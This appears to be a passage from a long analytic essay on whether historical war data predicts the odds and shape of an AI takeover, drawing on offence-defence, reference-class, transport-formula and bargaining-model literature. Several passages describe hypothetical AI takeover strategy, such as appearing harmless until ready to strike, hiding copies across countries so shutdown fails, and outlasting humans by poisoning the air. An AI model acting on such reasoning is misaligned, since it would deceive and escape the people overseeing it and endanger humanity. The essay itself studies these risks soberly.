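The distribution could also have changed for the worse. In the nineteenth century no army had the means to kill everyone. The Paraguayan War of 1864 to 1870 may have killed more than half of Paraguay's people, but it could not have spread across the world. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens can reach much further. Grilo points out that the area a nuclear first strike could destroy has fallen by 89 per cent since its peak in 1962, so weapons have not become more destructive in every respect. The research organisation RAND has directly studied whether any of these weapons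 could kill everyone, which depends on physics and biology.

Clauset is cautious about such extrapolations. Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile* reports Clauset's calculation that, if nothing changes, the median wait for a war with a billion battle deaths is 1,339 years, with a 5 per cent chance that it comes within 400. Clauset told Nautilus that no one should use such figures as predictions. They are meant to test the assumption of an unchanging distribution, which Clauset thinks fails over long periods because human history has been long enough for such a war and none has happened. One obvious difference is that the world had fewer than a billion people until about 1800, so a war that large was impossible before then.

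### Tabarrok's argument from stable death rates

In *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, the economics writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that death rates from war have not changed, even though weapons have changed so much. The offence-defence balance is how hard it is to attack something compared with defending it. People who fear AI often expect it to shift this balance towards attack, for example by making it much easier to design a virus than to develop a vaccine.

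Tabarrok's main evidence is a graph of deaths in conflict per person from 1400 to 2013. The death rate varies widely but has almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses in 1640 to tanks and aircraft in 1940. Tabarrok also notes that computing has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s without hackers overwhelming the internet, and that reading a genome has become about a million times cheaper without any visible rise in biological attacks.

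Tabarrok's tentative explanation is that every attacker is also a defender. An invader has to hold what it conquers, and hackers have to protect their own computers, so a technology that favours attack both helps and hurts everyone. A later essay, *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance*, adds that the more a new weapon threatens, the more its targets will spend to stop it. If $10,000 of drones could sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, a navy would pay for any defence that cost less than the carrier.

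The AI policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe replied in *Thoughts on The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, objecting first that death rates do not measure the balance between offence and defence. The First World War strongly favoured defenders, which is partly why it lasted so long and killed so many. Control of territory might be a better measure, and it has changed enormously. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30 per cent of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago surely held less than 1 per cent.

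O'Keefe also argues that a takeover needs only a temporary advantage. Many conquerors later lost their advantage and had to defend themselves, but by then they had already destroyed other peoples. And an AI system might not need to defend itself against its own weapons. If it made the air unbreathable, people would need sealed shelters to survive, while machines that no longer relied on human labour could keep operating much as before. This undercuts Tabarrok's explanation, which requires attackers to be vulnerable to what they invent.

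A fourth objection has held up less well. O'Keefe observed that the deadliest conflicts seemed to have become deadlier since 1600. Grilo replied that a few extreme wars cannot establish a trend, and O'Keefe said this had significantly changed their view.

One commenter on Tabarrok's essay pointed out that the graph has a logarithmic scale, so a line that looks fairly level includes swings between about 1 and 100 deaths a year per 100,000 people. Another suggested that death rates mostly reflect how many people a nation will sacrifice before it gives up, whatever weapons are used. The computing example has a similar flaw, because people put their money and business online only once encryption was good enough to protect them. Losses could therefore stay modest even if the balance between offense and defense changed a lot.

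A global death rate also depends on both how deadly the fighting is and how much of the world takes part. One comment on O'Keefe's reply gives the example of the English Civil War, which killed perhaps 4.5 per cent of the population but barely affected the global rate. In a conflict between AI systems and humanity, everyone would be on one of the two sides, so the death rate among the countries at war is the better comparison. That rate has sometimes been far higher than the global one.

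One reader made the more general point that only survivors can draw such graphs, so no graph could include an extinction. This selection effect would hide wars that killed everyone, but not wars that killed a third of humanity, and there are none of those in the data either.

There is also some theory to suggest that the balance can shift even if nobody invents a new weapon. Garfinkel and Dafoe, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled invasions and cyber attacks and found that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at first and defenders benefit later. Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender search for them independently:

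- If each finds 10, they will on average have one in common, which the defender fixes, and the attacker can use the other nine.
- If each finds 50, the attacker can use 25.
- If each finds 90, the attacker is back to nine.

AI that made both sides better at searching could therefore make software much less safe for a while before making it safer. Tabarrok might be right about the long run, but the dangerous period could still last long enough for a takeover. The Course Correct's *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt. 1* calls the idea of a single balance a misconception. If so, stability in one kind of conflict is weak evidence about stability in another.

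### An opponent with different reasons to stop

The death toll of a war depends on what each side can do and what it wants. Human victors usually want land, taxes, workers or security, and they must live on the same planet afterwards. The losers usually surrender long before they are all dead. States rarely disappear, for related reasons. Past death tolls therefore reflect the motives of people who had good reasons to stop fighting.

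The size of past nuclear explosions reflects what governments wanted as well as what they could build. In 1954 the physicist Edward Teller proposed a bomb about 200 times as powerful as the largest ever tested. No government built it, because it had no sensible military use. Past explosions therefore don't show that such a bomb was impossible, since nobody with the means to build one wanted it enough.

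An AI system might not share these reasons to stop. It might not need human workers, farmland or breathable air, and it might not accept a surrender if it expected people to rebel later. But it might have a different reason to stop, because as long as people run the power stations and repair the computers, killing them would probably shut it down too. Neither the power law nor Tabarrok's graph reflects these differences, because both are based only on wars between humans.

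Grilo thinks that past wars are strong evidence against extinction through an AI war, but that an astronomically low estimate of the overall risk of extinction from AI would make no sense. For that broader risk, Grilo prefers to look at how species have died out, often because a new species arrived and they had no time to adapt to it.

A limit on deaths would also not prevent a takeover that killed few people. Germany conquered Denmark in one morning in April 1940, and only a few dozen people died, because the Danish government saw that resistance was hopeless and surrendered. Wars tend to be bloodiest when both sides can keep fighting for years. If AI systems had an overwhelming advantage, the death toll could be close to zero.

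## When does evidence about one kind of conflict apply to another?

Evidence about past conflicts applies to a new kind of conflict if the same causes would decide the outcome and the past conflicts include cases with the same conditions. Wars between states meet this standard for only some claims about AI takeover.

### The reference class problem

Every event belongs to many classes, and an outcome can be common in one class and rare in another. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. An Englishman with tuberculosis belongs to both groups, so neither figure is enough for him to decide whether to go.

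The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. For Venn's traveller, that would be English people with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, if there were enough of them. This advice is little help with AI takeover, because the narrowest class would be past attempts by AI systems to take lasting control of humanity, and there have been none. Every wider class leaves out some feature of AI takeover, and Reichenbach's rule doesn't specify which features to keep. Wars between states involve organised violence but only human opponents, while the arrival of a new species in a habitat involves a non-human opponent but no governments or armies.

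People who treat probability as a degree of belief, instead of a frequency, still have to decide which facts to base their beliefs on. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that this problem arises in some form for every leading interpretation of probability. In his view, a probability is always relative to some condition, so "the chance of an AI takeover" is incomplete without one, such as "given that AI systems openly attack a major state".

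The reference class problem is milder for someone who makes many predictions at once, such as an insurer pricing a million policies. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that purely statistical tools can minimise the problem in such settings but cannot solve it for an individual case. An AI takeover is an individual case, so this limit would apply to it.

### Which similarities count

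In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued that other planets might be inhabited because, like Earth, they orbit the sun, turn on their axes and in some cases have moons. These similarities do little to explain why Earth has life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) uses Reid's argument as an example of a weak analogy, and reviews several attempts to explain what makes an analogy strong.

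One of the most influential came from the philosopher Mary Hesse, who distinguished horizontal from vertical relations. Horizontal relations are the similarities between two things, such as Earth and Mars both orbiting the sun. Vertical relations connect the features within one of them, such as Earth's water and its life. Hesse accepted an analogy only if it met three requirements:

- The two things share some observable features.
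- Those features are causally connected to the feature that the argument predicts.
- Nobody has shown that an essential property or cause is missing from the new case.

For example, physicists once understood heat by analogy with a flowing fluid. That analogy failed by Hesse's standard when they discovered that heat, unlike a fluid, is not conserved.

Hesse's rules are probably too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, and predicted that metal points would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between those properties and attraction to metal points, but his argument was still good. However, Franklin could propose an experiment to test his prediction, whereas nobody could safely stage an AI takeover to test a prediction about one.

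The philosopher Paul Bartha proposed a more flexible test. There must be a clear connection, in the familiar case, between the known similarities and the predicted one, and there must be no critical difference that would stop the same connection from holding in the new case. Which differences are critical depends on the argument. Take an AI system that has no territory:

- Surprise attacks tend to succeed because defenders need time to prepare. That reason does not depend on the attacker's having territory, so it could apply to an attack on computer networks that their owners have not yet secured.
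- Invasions tend to slow down because supplies must travel further as the army advances. An AI system that was gaining influence by persuasion would have no such supply line, so this finding would not apply to it.

Counting similarities would miss this, since both arguments compare the same two things.

### The transport formula

Statisticians have a more exact way to carry a finding from one setting to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results someone wants to apply to New York, where people are older on average. If the treatment works equally well for people of the same age in both cities, the result for New York is:

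P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is an age group. The term do(x) means that researchers assigned the treatment rather than letting patients choose it. Asterisks mark probabilities in New York, and Σ_z sums over the age groups. The formula multiplies the result for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products.

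The same method could in principle apply to wars. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the better-commanded side wins 70 per cent of conflicts against warned opponents and 90 per cent against unwarned ones. Suppose also that opponents were warned in 90 per cent of recorded wars but would be warned in only 20 per cent of takeover attempts.

| | Opponent warned | Opponent not warned | Better-commanded side wins |
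|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded wars | 90% | 10% | 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 90% = 72% |
| Takeover attempts | 20% | 80% | 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 90% = 86% |

For AI takeover, the historical evidence supports a chance of 86 per cent, rather than the 72 per cent obtained by applying the historical average directly. Adjusting the average requires only an estimate of how often humans would have a warning, not data on more wars.

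It does require that a warning would help humans against AI systems as much as it has helped states against each other. Pearl and Bareinboim show how such an assumption can fail when researchers measure a stand-in for what matters. Suppose the trial in Los Angeles recorded patients' language skills but not their ages, and age affects how well the treatment works. If New Yorkers have different language skills because they are older, researchers need to adjust the result. If they are the same age but learned languages earlier, the Los Angeles result applies as it stands, and adjusting it would introduce an error. The trial data can look identical in both cases, so a researcher has to know why the two cities differ.

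Researchers who study wars could easily make this mistake. They cannot directly observe whether a country expected an attack, so they might count it as warned if it had mobilised its army. A government that discovered an AI system in its power grid might call in engineers without mobilising its army. It would then count as unwarned, and the adjustment would overstate the attacker's chances.

Commanders also aren't assigned to armies at random. Countries with good generals may also have better schools and more money, in which case the 70 and 90 per cent figures would partly reflect wealth. And if AI systems and states had no mechanism in common, no evidence about states could be applied to AI systems using Pearl and Bareinboim's method.

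### Conditions that never occurred

The formula requires a result for every group in the new setting. The Correlates of War project counts an entity as a state only if it has territory and a population, so its list provides no result for an AI system that has neither.

Suppose such systems would make half of all takeover attempts, and the other half would resemble the attempts in the table and succeed 86 per cent of the time. The second half would contribute 43 percentage points to the overall success rate. The first half could contribute anything from 0 to 50, so the overall rate could be between 43 and 93 per cent.

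Recording more wars between states would not narrow that range. Boyarsky, Egami and Namkoong (2026) describe the same problem in *A Sensitivity Framework for Assessing External Validity*, where they try to predict the effect of small loans to poor households in Bosnia using experiments in six other countries. Six countries allow at most five independent comparisons, but the analysis had nine terms for local conditions such as interest rates and loan sizes. Studying more households in each country would make each result more precise but would not add a comparison.

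Boyarsky and colleagues recommend reporting a range, then adding assumptions one at a time to see how much each narrows it. In the takeover example, someone might assume that systems without territory would succeed at least 70 per cent of the time, since there would be nothing to invade. The range would then shrink to between 78 and 93 per cent. This narrowing comes entirely from the assumption, so anyone who doubts it should keep the wider range.

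Adding civil wars to the data would help somewhat, because rebels often start without territory. But they usually start without tanks and aircraft too. Suppose states won 50 per cent of their wars and rebels who lacked both territory and such weapons won 30 per cent. We could infer that lacking both lowered the chance of winning by 20 percentage points, but not how much of the drop came from each. An AI system with plenty of drones but no territory would lack only one of the two. Its chance of winning would be between 30 and 50 per cent if lacking either one can only hurt and the two effects add up, but could be outside that range otherwise.

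### Four checks

These ideas suggest four checks to make before applying evidence from past wars to AI takeover:

- **Same mechanism:** whatever produced the result in past wars would also operate in the new conflict.
- **Same range of values:** the past wars include conditions like those of the new conflict.
- **Same selection of cases:** the new conflict would come about in much the same way as the wars on the list, which began only because neither side backed down.
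- **Same meaning of victory:** winning a past war involved achieving something comparable to what AI systems would have to achieve.

Political scientists use a similar list. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) ask whether a finding holds across populations, treatments, outcomes and contexts.

Theory can help check whether the mechanism is the same in both kinds of conflict. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) argues that a model of interstate wars applies only to those wars, but that researchers can reuse the basic quantities it estimates in related settings. In a conflict with AI systems, one side would still be human, so a model's estimate of how many casualties governments accept before they give in might still apply to that side. It would not help predict when the AI systems would give in.

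The meaning of victory matters because many weaker states won by outlasting an enemy that could withdraw without risking its own survival. North Vietnam achieved its aims without being able to occupy Washington. AI systems that did as well as North Vietnam might secure their own survival, but they would not control humanity's future. Counting such wars as precedents for AI takeover would therefore make takeover look too easy. *The necessity of construct and external validity for deductive causal inference* (Esterling, Brady and Schwitzgebel, 2025) argues more generally that researchers cannot understand causes properly if they neglect what their measures stand for.

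Some arguments have to pass only some of the four checks. A claim about how plans fail applies to another kind of conflict if the mechanism is the same. An estimate of how much good tactics add also requires the same range of values, and a base rate normally has to pass all four checks.

### Skill beyond the human range

Because every recorded commander was human, past wars cannot show how much a commander far better than any human would gain.

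Curves that fit the same records equally well can give very different predictions outside the range of those records, as Grilo's did for deaths in war. King and Zeng's *When Can History Be Our Guide?* (2007) proved that the further a question lies from the data, the more the answer can depend on the choice of model. They point out that a model in which each extra year of education adds $1,000 to a person's salary also implies that 50 more years would add $50,000.

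To see how this affects military skill, suppose researchers could measure it in equal steps. In their invented records, evenly matched commanders each win half the time, a commander who is one step better than the opponent wins 58 per cent of wars, and one who is two steps better wins 63 per cent. At least two rules fit:

- Each step multiplies the odds of winning by 1.3. This predicts 57 per cent for one step and 63 per cent for two.
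- Each step adds five-eighths as much as the step before. This predicts 58 per cent and 63 per cent.

Fewer than a hundred wars are too few to distinguish a 57 per cent rate of victory from a 58 per cent rate. But for an AI commander ten steps better than its opponent, the first rule predicts victory in 93 per cent of wars and the second in 71 per cent.

Superhuman intelligence is an advantage in some games but not in others. In noughts and crosses, a sensible child can draw against any opponent, so it adds nothing. In chess, computer programs now beat the best humans almost every time. Records of games between humans would not have shown how much better than the world champion a player could be.

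We therefore can't tell from war data whether a superhuman commander would have a large or a small edge. Weisiger argues that even a perfect intelligence will often lose to an unpredictable enemy. No such intelligence has ever fought, so this argument has to rest on its account of how unpredictability works. Kokotajlo's argument from Cortés largely avoids the problem because it requires only an advantage that some humans have had over others.

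### The dispute over outside views

Forecasters call a prediction based on the statistics of similar cases an outside view, and one based on the details of the case itself an inside view. Outside views work well for everyday plans. In one study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it, which was when they said they usually finished. Their past experience would have given them a more accurate prediction than their plans did.

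People have disagreed for two decades about whether this lesson extends to AI. In an email exchange in 2005, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky maintained that no past situation is similar enough to AI to support an outside view. The economist Robin Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that looser comparisons can still be useful. He suggested collecting past predictions of events that supposedly resembled nothing before them and counting how many came true. Yudkowsky answered in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that people cannot make up a class that isn't immediately obvious and call the result an outside view. Hanson's proposed class has this weakness, because it would include both religious prophecies and physicists' early predictions of nuclear weapons, and the share that came true would depend heavily on how many of each someone included.

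Yudkowsky expanded the objection in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*. Past essays help predict when a student will finish a new one because the new case differs from the old ones no more than they differ from each other. Hanson had used the arrival of animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry to forecast the next leap in economic growth. Yudkowsky replied that one could just as easily compare self-improving AI to the origin of life, while a sceptic could compare it to failed prophecies of a new world. He calls this exchange of comparisons "reference class tennis" and prefers weak, vague predictions based on causes.

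Hanson objected in the comments that causal arguments have to simplify too. He argued that concepts such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement" leave out a lot, and that people should check how well predictions based on them have turned out. The criticism is fair, because a causal story can be detailed and still be wrong.

Under Yudkowsky's barrel test, past cases are good evidence about a new case if it differs from them no more than they differ from each other. Past wars meet this test better for some routes to AI takeover than for others. The Falklands War and the Eastern Front of the Second World War were very different, although in both, governments sent human soldiers to fight for territory. A drone war between AI systems and a state might differ from each of them about as much as they differ from each other. A takeover by persuasion would differ from both much more.

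In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo asks people to stop using the term, which he says now covers extrapolating trends, deferring to experts and even dismissing ideas because they sound weird. He guesses that only about a fifth of its uses involve reference classes, so people trust weaker methods because of a stronger one's success. He still favours reference classes, but reserves the term "reference class" for large samples of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an analogy, which would include his own comparison with the conquistadors.

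One reviewer objected that people also misuse words like "truth", and said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved the reviewer's own judgment. The reviewer offered milder advice, which was to consider saying something more specific. Kokotajlo called that advice very sensible but stood by his request.

A newer complaint is that people who worry about AI can dismiss any evidence from history. In *But AI is Different*, AgentMa (2026) argues that they do this by placing superintelligence outside every reference class, assuming that enough intelligence will overcome any obstacle, and describing future systems vaguely enough to differ from past cases in whatever way suits the argument. AgentMa adds that historians still disagree about what ended slavery, despite having full archives, so armchair predictions about something unprecedented should be even less reliable.

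In a comment on *But AI is Different*, Luci, which identifies itself as an autonomous AI agent, replies that this point applies equally to sceptics, because people who know too little to say that AI is unlike past cases also know too little to say which past cases it is like. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, draws its lessons from past technological revolutions and rejects the idea of AI as an agent that determines its own future. Anyone who accepts that comparison will expect slow change and see little point in studying wars, but they still need to justify the comparison. Luci concludes that people should be very uncertain, and therefore cautious. The uncertainty follows from the argument, but how much caution it justifies also depends on what people would have to give up.

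Both sides can make their claims easier to test by being specific. "AI is different" is almost impossible to refute, but "AI systems would not surrender because of hunger" identifies a mechanism from past wars that would be missing. A sceptic can then ask whether power cuts would affect AI systems the way hunger affects an army.

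## Would a conflict with AI systems begin the way wars between states begin?

A conflict with AI systems could begin as wars between states do, because the two sides misjudge each other's strength or because neither trusts the other to keep a deal. It could also begin without humans knowing there was a dispute to settle, which is rare between states. This matters when using past wars as evidence, because lists of wars include only the disputes that governments failed to settle.

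### The bargaining model of war

Wars destroy things that both sides want. Two governments could avoid those losses by agreeing beforehand on roughly the outcome a war would produce. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon used a simple bargaining model to ask why they sometimes fail to reach such an agreement.

Suppose states A and B both claim a territory worth 1. If they fought, A would win with probability 0.6, the winner would take the whole territory, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1.

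- A expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from a war, so it prefers any share above 0.5.
- B expects 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, so it prefers any deal that leaves A with less than 0.7.

Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 is therefore better than war for both sides. These splits make up the bargaining range. If A wins with probability p and the two sides' costs of war are c_A and c_B, the range runs from p − c_A to p + c_B, so its width is the sum of the two costs.

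Greater strength lets A demand more without making war more likely. If A's chance of winning were 0.9, the range would run from 0.8 to 1, which is just as wide. B should then give up most of the territory without a fight, much as Czechoslovakia surrendered to Germany in March 1939.

The range can disappear if the two sides disagree about who would win. Suppose A thinks its chance of winning is 0.8, while B thinks A's chance is 0.5. A expects 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 from a war, so it will accept no less than that. B expects 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so it will let A have no more than 0.6. No split satisfies both, because their estimates differ by 0.3 and their combined losses from war are only 0.2.

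Governments could try to settle such disagreements by comparing evidence, but each has a reason to bluff, because a state that looks stronger or more willing to fight gets a better deal. Its rival therefore has little reason to believe what it claims.

Even a government that knows all this may choose to risk a war. In one version of the model, two states divide $100, and each has an even chance of winning all of it in a war. Fighting would cost A $20, so A expects to get $30 from a war. A knows only that fighting would cost B between $0 and $50, with every amount equally likely. A makes one demand, and B either accepts or fights. If A demands $50, B will always accept. If A demands $65, B will fight if its cost is below $15, which has a 30 per cent chance. A then expects 0.7 × $65 + 0.3 × $30 = $54.50, which is more than the $50 it could get without risking war.

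This example comes from *War Is in the Error Term* (Gartzke 1999), which put the chance of war at 50 per cent. *Testing War in the Error Term* (Coletta and Gartzke 2003) corrected the calculation and showed that the chance depends on what war would cost each side. If fighting cost A nothing, A's best demand would be $75, and the chance of war really would be 50 per cent. An AI system with copies hidden in many countries might come close to that position, because it could lose a fight and still survive.

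### The selection effect

Gartzke argues that wars are hard to predict. If both governments can see that one army is much larger, they will account for that in the deal they reach, so the remaining cause of war is something at least one of them could not see. Gartzke compares this to a poker game in which each player is dealt the same hand every round. The players would soon learn who had the best hand, and nobody else would bet.

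If governments settle most of their lopsided disputes, the disputes that become wars will be more evenly matched than disputes in general. Imagine 100 disputes between states. In 60, one side is much stronger and would win a war 95 per cent of the time. The other 40 are balanced, and the slightly stronger side would win 55 per cent of the time. Only 5 of the lopsided disputes lead to war, compared with 35 of the balanced ones.

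| | Crises | Stronger side would win | Wars | Stronger side wins, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lopsided | 60 | 57 | 5 | 4.75 |
| Balanced | 40 | 22 | 35 | 19.25 |
| **Total** | **100** | **79 (79%)** | **40** | **24 (60%)** |

The stronger side would win 60 per cent of these 40 wars, but it would win 79 per cent of wars if every crisis led to one. War data can therefore understate how much resources matter. The measures of strength that researchers have tested on past wars might predict winners better if disputes turned into wars at random.

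If AI systems are the weaker side, this effect should make people less worried. The weaker side won 40 per cent of the invented wars but would have won only 5 per cent of the lopsided crises. Someone who gave clearly weaker AI systems a 40 per cent chance of winning would overestimate their chance by a factor of eight.

If AI systems are the stronger side, people should be more worried than the list of wars suggests. Going by the list, the AI systems would win 60 per cent of the time, but in a lopsided conflict they would win 95 per cent of the time. People who understood this might surrender, so the AI systems could gain control without a war.

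The distortion could also be in the opposite direction. If 30 lopsided crises and 10 balanced ones had led to war, the stronger side would have won 85 per cent of the wars, compared with 79 per cent of all crises. That could happen if weak states often overestimated their chances. Gartzke thinks researchers need to study the "shadow sample" of similar crises that ended peacefully, because a list of wars leaves out the disputes that governments settled.

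### Disagreement about who would win

Goldstein uses the bargaining model to argue that there is a significant chance of war between humanity and AI systems with roughly human-level power. One reason is that both sides would find it unusually hard to estimate who would win. States often fight neighbours they have fought before, with weapons whose effects they know. Nobody has fought a war against AI systems, and an AI system's score on a multiple-choice test does not translate into a chance of victory. Biological and chemical weapons might not affect an AI system. Researchers also have only a limited understanding of how these systems make decisions.

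Two sides can find a contest hard to predict and still agree on the odds. If humans and AI systems both gave each side a 50 per cent chance of winning, they could make a deal. Goldstein replies that they might analyse the same evidence differently, and that many people will not believe that an AI system could fight at all. Suppose that each side would lose 10 per cent of the value of what was at stake by fighting. Humans who were certain of winning would offer the AI systems at most 10 per cent, but AI systems that put their own chance of winning at 30 per cent would want at least 20 per cent, so the two sides could not agree on a division.

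Whether two sides can avoid war also depends on what they hide from each other. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, survey the formal theory and distinguish secrets about the cost of fighting from secrets about military strength. If only the costs are secret, a mediator can propose dividing the territory in proportion to each side's strength, and both will accept. If strength is secret, no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace. A strong side will settle only for a large share, and a weak side will pretend to be strong to get one too. The only way to discourage this is to make large demands carry some risk of war. AI systems would create this harder problem, because people have trouble measuring what these systems can do.

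An AI system might also bluff differently from a state. A state usually benefits from looking strong, but an AI system that revealed both dangerous abilities and aims of its own would probably not get a better offer, because its developer could shut it down. It would do better to appear harmless until it was ready to act. States have launched surprise attacks too, but their victims usually knew there was a dispute, whereas people attacked by an AI system might not. Japan and the United States, for example, had been negotiating for months before the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

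In that case the selection effect would work differently. Humans could not avoid a lopsided conflict by making concessions, because the AI system would not have demanded any. The AI system alone would decide when the conflict began, and it could wait until it was likely to win.

### Shifts in power and the timing of an attack

War can also break out when both sides agree about who would win, if their relative strength is about to change. Suppose humans and AI systems have to divide something worth 1 this year and another 1 next year. Whoever wins a war this year keeps both, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. Humans would win with probability 0.8 this year, but only 0.2 next year.

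- If humans fight now, they expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5.
- If they wait, they can get at most 1 this year. Next year the AI systems will concede at most 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, which makes 1.3 in total.

Humans therefore do better by fighting now. Both sides would prefer a lasting deal that gave humans 0.8 each year. It would be worth 1.6 to humans and 0.4 to the AI systems, which expect only 0.3 from war. But nothing would make the AI systems keep to the deal once they were stronger.

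A smaller shift would not cause this problem. If humans' chance fell only to 0.7, the AI systems would concede up to 0.8 next year, and peace could be worth as much as 1.8 to humans. Powell (2006) similarly finds that large, rapid shifts in power can cause bargaining to fail even when a bargaining range exists. Goldstein expects AI to produce such shifts, because training with more data and computing power makes systems more capable, some abilities appear suddenly, and AI systems may help improve their successors.

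A preventive war is an attack meant to stop a rival from growing stronger. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 for this purpose. By the same reasoning, humans would have a motive to act early against AI systems, and the AI systems would have a motive to delay a conflict or hide their progress.

Some possible deals would shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples include deals about whether an AI system may improve itself and whether people may keep a switch that turns it off. A compromise that allowed a little self-improvement would make the system slightly stronger in the next round of bargaining. Baliga and Sjöström call a related problem Ethelred's trap, after the English king who paid Danish invaders to leave and so gave them the means to return and demand more. They note that a series of short-term deals can sometimes avoid war if payments increase the rival's power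 only gradually. For example, people might rent computing power to an AI system by the month instead of giving it a data centre.

Gartzke doubts that preventive wars are common. If a side fights because it cannot trust its rival's future promises, it has no reason to trust a peace treaty either, so the war must continue until one side can no longer fight. Governments should foresee how terrible such a war would be and usually avoid it. This is a good reason to expect few preventive wars between states, but it is less reassuring about AI, because people lose little by acting early as long as they can turn a system off. The danger would grow once people depended on a system too much to turn it off, or it had copied itself to places they could not reach.

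A state may also start a pre-emptive war, attacking because it fears that the other side is about to attack. This requires an advantage to striking first. Suppose that in the original example, where A would win with probability 0.6, attacking first adds 0.15 to either side's chance of winning. A would then win with probability 0.75 if it attacked first, and B with probability 0.55 if B did. After subtracting the cost of war, A wants at least 0.65 of the territory and B wants at least 0.45, which together exceed the whole territory. Each side would rather strike first than accept any deal the other would offer. Humans and AI systems might face the same problem if a sudden cyber attack could disable an opponent's defences.

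### Keeping a war limited

Even states at war often observe limits. China and the United States fought each other in Korea in the early 1950s without attacking each other's home territory. They did not need a signed agreement, because a border is an obvious place to stop and each side could retaliate if the other crossed it. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious stopping places focal points.

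Goldstein worries that humans and AI systems would share few focal points. AI systems might have no cities, territory or civilians, so they could not promise to spare human civilians in exchange for the safety of their own. Many of the computers they ran on might be inside human cities, where people could not bomb them without killing the residents. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect. Another idea is to publish a list that matches each human city to a group of computers that people would destroy in retaliation if the city were destroyed.

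A war without limits would be more destructive, but it might also be less likely to start. In the bargaining model, the more the two sides expect to lose by fighting, the wider the range of deals they both prefer to war. Nuclear-armed states have been cautious with each other partly for this reason. AI systems would be equally cautious only if such a war threatened them too.

### When one side is vastly stronger

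Goldstein leaves out vastly stronger AI systems, which would lose very little by fighting. If such systems had a 0.99 probability of winning and would lose only 0.001 of the disputed value by fighting, they would refuse any share below 0.989. The model still has a bargaining range, so it predicts a peaceful settlement, but humans would keep only about 1 per cent of what was in dispute. If the dispute was over control of the future, that settlement would itself be an AI takeover.

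### Legal rights for AI systems

Could humans give AI systems a reason to prefer peace? Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that the law could do so by letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for damage. At present companies own their AI systems and may delete or retrain them as they like, and the police and courts would support them. A system with aims of its own should therefore expect people to shut it down, and a threat of further punishment gives it no extra reason to behave. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these illustrative payoffs:

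| | AI systems attack | AI systems do not attack |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans attack** | 1,000 each | Humans 5,000, AI systems 0 |
| **Humans do not attack** | Humans 0, AI systems 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Humans and AI systems would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would prefer peace to mutual attack. A treaty would not solve this, because if one side broke the treaty and won, no court would be left to enforce it. Giving AI systems a right not to be shut down would not reliably solve it either, because they would gain from that right only at humans' expense, and humans would be tempted to withdraw it.

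Small trades are easier to enforce. An AI system might design a vaccine in exchange for computing time, and a court could order either party to pay if it broke the agreement. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades both have gained more than the 5,000 they could have won by attacking.

That result depends on how much less each side values later gains than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein leave out this discounting and write that including it would generally just mean that more trades were needed. This is true only if the discounting is very slight. If each trade is worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series of trades is worth only 3,000 in total, so attacking would always be better.

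Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that each side should still attack if it expects the other to, so peace requires trust even between patient traders. It requires less trust when trade is worth more. If lasting trade is worth 5,100 to each side, a side does better by attacking once it thinks the other is more than 9 per cent likely to attack. If trade is worth 15,000, that threshold rises to about 91 per cent.

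There is some evidence that trade makes people more peaceful. In one experiment that Salib and Goldstein cite, researchers let Israelis trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks, which made them more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were major trading partners and could both expect to keep needing what the other produced. AI systems might stop needing anything from humans. Salib and Goldstein argue that a system short of computer chips could still gain by hiring people, even if it was better than them at every task, because people do not need chips to live. But a system short of energy would have a reason to take the energy people use.

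### Barnett's case for trade over war

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett argues that AI systems would probably prefer trade even if they could win a war. Fighting uses up resources and risks defeat, while a system that obeyed the law could become very rich. If humans were weak enough to be beaten easily, they would also pose little threat, so there would be less to gain by beating them. In an outline of this argument, Barnett guessed that the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next 50 years was perhaps 10 per cent.

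Barnett also doubts that any one AI system would become strong enough to try. Wealth among people, revenue among companies and power among nations are unequal, but one party rarely holds more than 80 per cent of the total. He expects many AI systems to compete and to get better at working together only gradually, so people would have time to notice and respond.

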